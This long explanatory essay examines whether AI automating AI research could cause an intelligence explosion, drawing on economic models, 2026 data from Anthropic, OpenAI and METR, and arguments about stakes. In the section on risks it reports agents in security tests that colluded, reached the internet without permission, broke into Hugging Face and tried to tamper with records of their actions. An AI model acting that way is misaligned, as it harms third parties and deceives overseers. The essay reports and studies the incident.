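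An estimate of r below 1 is evidence against an explosion when the other inputs are fixed, but an estimate above 1 is not enough to predict one, because it doesn't measure how quickly the limit on parallel work is rising. Trammell doesn't estimate that rate, and he says hardly anyone has studied it.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can share code and experiment logs, and a new one can start with everything an existing one knows. But copies of a model also share its biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

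*Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic, arguing that adding agents and compute to a problem brings more and more repetition and loss. It also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress gets harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence. Trammell's model makes the point about repetition precise enough to test, but no measurements yet support either side.

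### Feedback through chips and money

Even if software research can't sustain an acceleration alone, it might do so together with progress in other fields. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips make software research more productive. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either field raises its own rate of progress by 0.7% and the other field's by 0.4%. Neither field would accelerate by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. If both improve by 1%, the rate of progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates because this is more than the technology has improved.

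Davidson and colleagues extend this to any number of research sectors with a network model. They find that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent explosive growth, provided AI takes them over quickly enough.

Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on which tasks are likely to resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, offers a way to organise such data once they exist. In his model, the effect of AI on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

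The wider feedback would also be slower, because new chips and data centres take years to build. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, growth reaches an asymptote within six years, far faster than any economy has ever grown, but the early part of that period might not look like an explosion. A similar feedback already exists within AI companies, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. It doesn't depend on growth in the whole economy, and estimates based on software alone leave it out.

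### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter definition than Chan and colleagues'. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration is whether the product of three numbers is above 1: the returns to research effort, the extent to which better AI increases that effort, and the extent to which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable.

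Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their calibration, acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be. They add that it has been strengthening, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

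In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and the 9% is an estimate of this effect.

Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, sees a much larger gap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He links his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the disagreement probably comes mostly from the numbers put into the equations.

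Estimates of how fast AI development becomes more efficient vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for AI development as a whole. They also cite a study of pretraining alone, which found only 2.5-fold progress a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. The returns to research effort are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so using 2.5-fold instead of tenfold progress would make the feedback about 2.5 times weaker, although the lower figure covers only pretraining.

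The benefit from AI assistance is just as uncertain. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive figures about AI come with sharply diminishing returns. He takes OpenAI's data as evidence that the feedback loop is weak, so he seems to give less weight to reported speedups than Cunningham and colleagues do. Getting from their result to his would not take extreme assumptions. If one of their three numbers were 2.5 times lower than they think and another were half as large, the feedback would have to become about 8 times as strong, rather than 1.7 times.

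Naam also argues against a more dramatic scenario, in which AI jumps to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. He still expects extremely rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He and Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself when they wrote. Even if his estimate of 5 to 10 is correct, it describes the gap at one moment and is little help in predicting how long the gap will last if each new model strengthens the loop.

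Later evidence suggests that AI progress is speeding up. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had made two years' progress in one year, by the standards of earlier years. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. These estimates don't settle whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing, which is Cunningham and colleagues' test of whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

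### Spurts, data and missing numbers

Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". A spurt would end when the parts that AI can't improve limit progress, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of what the chip can do, no amount of intelligence can improve it more than twofold.

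An acceleration might also occur only in skills whose results a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics, programming and algorithm design. This would be enough to sustain the self-improvement loop, which only requires AI to get better at AI research, but the effect on the rest of the economy could be much smaller.

Training data could impose a similar limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. Training on tasks that a computer can grade avoids this shortage. This method suits AI research fairly well, since agents can test a change and see whether it helped. It suits biology less well, because experiments with living cells are slow and give noisy results.

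Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion fits the evidence. This is a modest claim, because the same evidence also fits progress that speeds up for a while and then slows down. They expect the gap to the threshold for an explosion to narrow as companies automate more of their research.

Better estimates would require figures that only AI companies have. To calculate how fast research effort has grown, economists need to know how these companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found rough public estimates for staff and experiments, but no data on the compute that companies use to run such systems, which is the input that would multiply in an intelligence explosion.

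## What has been observed as AI takes over AI research

During 2026, AI companies began publishing some of the figures that economists had been missing. Such figures can support three conclusions that are easily confused. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on some index of ability. If AI takes over nearly all the work and the models still gain 10 points a year, the laboratory has automated its research without speeding it up. If the gain rises to 20 points a year and stays there, AI has brought a one-time speedup. If the gain keeps rising, to 20 points, then 40, then 80, without added chips or staff, the self-improvement loop is sustaining itself. By December 2026, companies had reported extensive automation and METR had found evidence of a speedup at Anthropic, but nobody had shown a self-sustaining loop.

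### How much of the work AI does

AI's contribution is easiest to measure in code. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In an October securities filing, the company put the share for September above 90%.

The amount of code has grown too. In a post on AI that builds itself, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines does not measure their quality. By the third quarter, according to the filing, the figure had passed 45 times. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so lines of code had become a very poor guide to research progress.

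The share of research that AI leads is more informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies publish this share, along with figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues give the starting figure as 1% in March. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings and may have overstated Claude's share. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the upward trend, so the trend is more reliable. But the share can also rise because AI does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, and in that case it doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced.

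*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures don't measure output, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful.

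OpenAI found that agents' success rates on tasks its researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to follow up. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

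OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. As agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and delay the rest of the work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had added a lot of compute since 2025, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase.

### Whether researchers get more done

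The most reliable way to measure the benefit of AI tools is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR ran such trials with software developers, but in February METR (2026) concluded that its newest data were unreliable. Developers were increasingly refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most are the most likely to refuse, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once.

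Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks may be adding less important ones. Looking back, participants put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

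Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents help researchers (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic itself warned against assuming that quality had stayed the same.

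### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Researchers might get far more done without their models improving any faster, so METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

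The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Different analyses of the same benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It is unsure how far this applies to work without clear answers.

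Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after. Scores from newer internal models make the single-jump explanation much harder to defend, and they raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who follow only released models could easily have missed the acceleration.

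Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it has set for itself, has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The threshold applies if automation is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

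In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public data can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

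METR says that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and said this evidence could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Economists need much the same information to estimate the returns to research effort. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

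### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current speedup, but its reasons for that figure are redacted. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

People can also speed up AI research by finding a better method. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of AI progress. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Someone who saw only the rising scores might have thought that AI was improving itself.

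Reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result, because the first of them appeared in 2024, well before the acceleration at Anthropic. But human discoveries did contribute. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the early part of the speedup, in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for the unusually large jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, during the period in which METR measured faster progress. After interviewing its staff, the company called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". METR's 80% applies only to the speedup as it stood in October, so both statements can be true, but AI's share over the whole year would then be lower.

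Compute is the other rival explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, but researchers also use compute for experiments, which Tadepalli (2026) considers in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and concludes that AI's share of the speedup is below 50%.

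In that formula, if labour and compute grow by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. Applying this to METR's 80% gives 44%. When explaining Anthropic's past year, it is reasonable to credit AI with the extra chips too, on the grounds that the company would not have wanted them otherwise. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen without more chips, so assessing whether one is possible requires separating labour's contribution from that of compute. Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company's actual spending on experiments would be better evidence.

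Cotra assumes that AI did cause the doubling and estimates how much it must be helping each researcher. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause, she uses 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labour and compute matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because faster progress has been using up the easy ideas sooner.

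Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same doubling would need much less extra labour if experiments received many more chips, and because METR's own survey shows that people's impressions of speed can differ widely from their impressions of value.

### Skills with and without clear answers

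Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning its models already score so high that there is little room left to show improvement. METR's time horizon, the length of largely software tasks that models complete half the time, is one way around this because evaluators can keep adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

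Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, however short that time is. The earlier version of the graph had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The difference between the earlier and updated doubling times is small, and METR has changed the tasks, so it is weak evidence of acceleration. Time horizons also measure only how capable the models are, not whether people or AI made the improvements.

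Choosing a research direction is harder to train for than programming, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. In 2026, researchers ran "shadow evaluations" in which Claude Opus 4.8 attempted two of their own research questions, and they rejected its work on both. These evaluations tested research ability directly, but they covered only two questions and one model, and Anthropic has since introduced Opus 5.5.

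METR's November tests, which used different tasks, found a similar weakness in more recent models. The models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

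Chan and colleagues cite some successes on less routine work. AI systems have found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. An automated system also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Current models can therefore exercise some research judgement, but people still supply most of it, and it may become the bottleneck as other work gets faster.

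### Experiments with self-improving systems

Unlike company figures, small experiments can show how AI would improve with less human help, because researchers can let a system train itself for several rounds and record what happens. *What Improves, Who Drives It* covers methods including STaR, in which a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter selects some of the results, and the model trains on them before trying again. In R-Zero, one model learns to set problems while another learns to solve them. Absolute Zero makes up its own problems and checks the answers by running code.

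These systems get better at reasoning without people writing every example. The survey separates the agent that does the tasks from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and decides which to adopt. If the improver works the same way every round, the agent may become much better at mathematics without becoming any better at improving agents.

Suppose a system scores 40, 50, 57, 61 and 63 on a test over five generations. Each generation beats the last, but an unchanging improvement procedure with shrinking gains could produce the same scores. To test whether the ability to improve has grown, researchers could have the improvers from the first and fifth generations each work on a copy of the same agent with the same amount of compute. If the later improver raised the agent's score more, that would be evidence of recursive improvement. Showing that the process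 accelerates would take several more generations, with each improver beating the previous one by enough to offset the increasing difficulty of further improvement.

Self-improvement can also go wrong. Language models that try to correct their own answers sometimes make them worse, though they do better when a reliable check identifies the errors. A change that helps with one task can undo an earlier improvement, and an automated grader may reward something other than what the researchers wanted. Such errors can build up over many rounds, so improvement in the first few rounds is not much evidence about the next fifty.

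### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

The evidence from Anthropic covers a much larger system. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who works on the intelligence explosion at Forethought, considers what that evidence shows about the loop. METR's assessment strongly persuaded him that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow.

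He divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The assessment changed his view of the first step most, because a moderate gain in ability seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour. It changed his view of the second only slightly. He thinks extra labour roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks but not a later shortage. On the third step, some recent progress came from AI being easier to improve than people had expected, especially through reinforcement learning.

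Davidson's conclusion about compute depends on the extra labour having caused the doubling. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly increased the compute for experiments at the same time, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed number of chips. Evidence from OpenAI suggests that its researchers had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. An increase in chips assigned to other models offset about 85% of that drop. This doesn't show how much the shortage was slowing the researchers down.

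Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't check whether METR assumed that the company would keep adding compute. If it did, the finding is evidence that progress at Anthropic will get faster, but not that the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself.

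Maintaining a doubled pace requires AI to contribute more and more, because, as Cotra notes, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Progress would slow down again if AI's contribution stopped growing. If the contribution grows faster than needed to maintain the doubled pace, progress accelerates further, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

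METR compared two periods, so it could measure only one change in pace. A one-time speedup and the start of a self-sustaining loop would look the same in that comparison.

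## The argument from the stakes for humanity

Many people who want more research think the uncertainty about whether AI progress will keep accelerating is a reason to start now, because so much depends on the answer. Their argument has four premises:

1. If an intelligence explosion happened, its effects would be enormous.
2. The chance of one is not negligible.
3. Research done beforehand could improve the outcome.
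4. Waiting for better evidence may mean waiting too long.

The argument's conclusion is that research on the intelligence explosion hypothesis is worth its cost now. This conclusion depends on all four premises. If research could not influence the event, the event's enormous scale would be no reason to fund research, and if people could study it just as well later, there would be no hurry.

### How large the effects would be

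Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that an intelligence explosion, if real, was "probably the most important phenomenon in the history of Earth-originating intelligent life". He thought it would plausibly shape the future of the visible universe more than any other event, if no aliens are within range of our telescopes. Whether a very fast explosion was good or bad depended, in his view, on the AI's goals. He had once been much more optimistic. Thorstad quotes his 2001 declaration that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". The premise concerns only the size of the effects, so optimists and pessimists can both accept it.

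In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think at their normal speed, so it would be like facing a normal century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

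The benefits MacAskill and Moorhouse name include much longer healthy lives and enough wealth for everyone to live in a way today's billionaires would envy. Besides AI turning against people, the dangers include engineered diseases, far larger nuclear arsenals, and dictatorships that use AI surveillance and automated armies to stay in power indefinitely. By one calculation, armed drones the size of large beetles, one for every person on Earth, would fit inside one large aircraft hangar.

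Chan and colleagues' September 2026 warning has 22 authors. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a news report for Axios, noted that they include OpenAI's chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki), Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Eric Horvitz) and a co-founder of Anthropic (Jack Clark). Horvitz is the most surprising of them, because he co-wrote the 2012 report in which a panel of AI researchers complained about people dwelling on radical long-term outcomes. The list shows that people who know the technology well take the possibility seriously. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since some of them work for companies trying to automate AI research and may overestimate how well that will go.

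Chan and colleagues describe three risks. The first is that AI would improve faster than society could adapt. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both speed up. But a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

People could also lose control of AI. As they do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and less of the expertise needed to fix them. A system with bad goals could also pass those goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Olson adds that OpenAI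 and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had caused no known harm. These incidents show that companies can't reliably contain the systems they already have, which makes much faster progress more worrying.

The third is that an explosion would weaken the checks on power within and between countries. These checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A government that had automated its main functions would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power.

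Chan and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the effects would be so severe. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it became so in general, which would give society more time. AI might also speed up safety research. Other countries and companies might catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers.

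The step from better AI to faster progress in everything else is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 10,000-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. They expect it to grow at least ten-billion-fold once AI matches human researchers. The margin is much smaller in a model they try in a footnote, where each further increase in the number of researchers helps less because some work has to be done in sequence. In that model, ten million times the research effort raises technological growth about thirteenfold, from 1.5% a year to just under 20%. This would be barely enough for a century of progress in a decade, and the model leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They concede that with this included, "the case no longer seems clear".

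The first premise can be true even without a century of progress in a decade. An AI system could escape control, or help a small group seize power, in an economy that otherwise looked much like today's. However, advanced AI would bring many of the same dangers even if it arrived slowly. An explosion would mostly leave less time to deal with them, so advocates shouldn't count the whole danger of advanced AI as the stakes of the explosion hypothesis.

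### Whether the chance is more than negligible

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and wrote in March 2025 that it might well begin within a decade. Chan and colleagues say the evidence suggests an intelligence explosion could happen, but they give no probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that numbers of this kind deserve little trust. They were writing about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but much of their reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion. A forecaster can support a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers have some of both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to work out how often large ones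 should occur. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months on the exercise and had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

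A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Such events are so rare, though, that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to see the difference in their scores under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts, which would push the estimates up.

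Nobody should treat a probability such as 10% as a measurement. But an intelligence explosion is easier to study than extinction, because it is an earlier step and has measurable causes. Economists have a model of when research would accelerate, though it is far less reliable than the physics of asteroids. Their estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, and AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This evidence can't support a precise probability, but it makes one as low as one in a million very hard to defend.

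An unreliable estimate may also be too low, as one reader commented under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. Hickman, who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy.

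The disagreement matters more for regulation than for research. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on AI, such as limits on releasing open models, when governments justify them with numbers that they can't explain to the people burdened by the restrictions. They don't object to academic forecasting. They also recommend measuring how AI changes the way people do their jobs, which a study of how much AI speeds up AI researchers would do. Its results would be useful for economic policy even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

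### Pascal's mugging

If the stakes are high enough, multiplying them by even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Pascal's mugging, a later thought experiment, applies the same reasoning to a finite reward. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and give you an enormous number of happy years of life. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you assign to his promise, he can name a number of years large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

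Thorstad discussed the problem in a 2025 podcast interview with Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Some people argue that the future could contain 10^40 people. If so, an action with only a 10^−20 chance of bringing that future about would be worth 10^20 lives in expectation, far more than any charity could save today. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always ranks a tiny chance of a good enough outcome above a guaranteed benefit.

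Thorstad admits that fanaticism is hard to avoid. One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. But if a world of ten billion people is already half as good as any world could be, adding 10^297 more people would do no more good than the first ten billion did, which seems arbitrary. Another way is to ignore very small probabilities. Thorstad thinks this is right but hard to turn into a rule that doesn't cause problems of its own, and he isn't sure where he stands.

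Research on the intelligence explosion doesn't have to wait for a solution to Pascal's mugging, because the mugging works only when the probability is tiny. The mugger promises an enormous reward for your wallet but gives no evidence, so his argument depends entirely on the size of the reward, which he can increase at will. You also have no more reason to believe him than a second stranger who promises the same reward if you keep your wallet. By contrast, people with a 5% chance of a house fire would take precautions without thinking about 10^40 future lives, and they could look for evidence that the chance was higher or lower.

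A good way to check whether an argument relies on a tiny chance of enormous stakes, a mistake known as Pascal's mugging, is to reduce the stakes to an ordinary size. If an intelligence explosion had a 5% chance of happening and would endanger a hundred million people alive today, that would be a good reason to study it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion, and supports the research only because trillions of people might live later, is making the mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the challenges that worry them without assuming that one cares about the distant future.

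Even if the probability of an intelligence explosion is high, the argument for funding a particular study can still be a case of Pascal's mugging, because a research grant does good only if its results change what happens. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 10%, but the chance that the study would prevent a disaster if an explosion came is one in a billion. An advocate who defends the study by multiplying that chance by 10^40 lives is still relying on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. The chance that a whole field of research makes a difference could be much higher, but advocates need some evidence that it is.

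### Whether early research helps

Thorstad doubts that research done long before an intelligence explosion would still apply when it happened. Safety methods for the expert systems of earlier decades, which followed explicit logical rules, might be largely irrelevant to today's neural networks. Methods for current systems could become obsolete in the same way.

Early work on the intelligence explosion has a mixed record. Good described the feedback loop about sixty years before anyone could observe AI doing a substantial share of AI research, so people knew what to look for. But the growth equation that researchers now use came from economics, and most of the data came from AI companies. Yudkowsky's 2013 research proposal resembles what economists later did, though the economists had their own models to start from.

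Taking the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously has not always made people more cautious. Thorstad lists Anthropic among the organisations where the hypothesis influenced discussions of existential risk, and Anthropic has since automated a large part of its own AI research. Anyone who counts the safety research inspired by early work on the hypothesis as a benefit should also ask how far that work encouraged people to build the technology, though this example doesn't prove that it did harm.

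The need for warning signs is a better argument for early research. If each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggested choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace gave METR something definite to check in 2026, but the threshold would have been far more useful if researchers had developed better ways to measure the pace a few years earlier.

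Research could also help people choose between opposite plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse want decision-makers to have more time, and their suggestions include slowing the explosion down and starting it earlier. If developers found more software improvements now, fewer would be left for AI to find later, so the fastest phase might be slower and shorter. But starting earlier would be a terrible mistake if plenty of improvements remained and nobody knew how to control the resulting systems. The choice depends partly on how much room for improvement software has left, which nobody knows yet.

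### Whether the window for action closes

Chan and colleagues end by warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious could easily finish too late.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some opportunities might disappear even before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops it first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to make that offer. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of this influence if AI can do their jobs.

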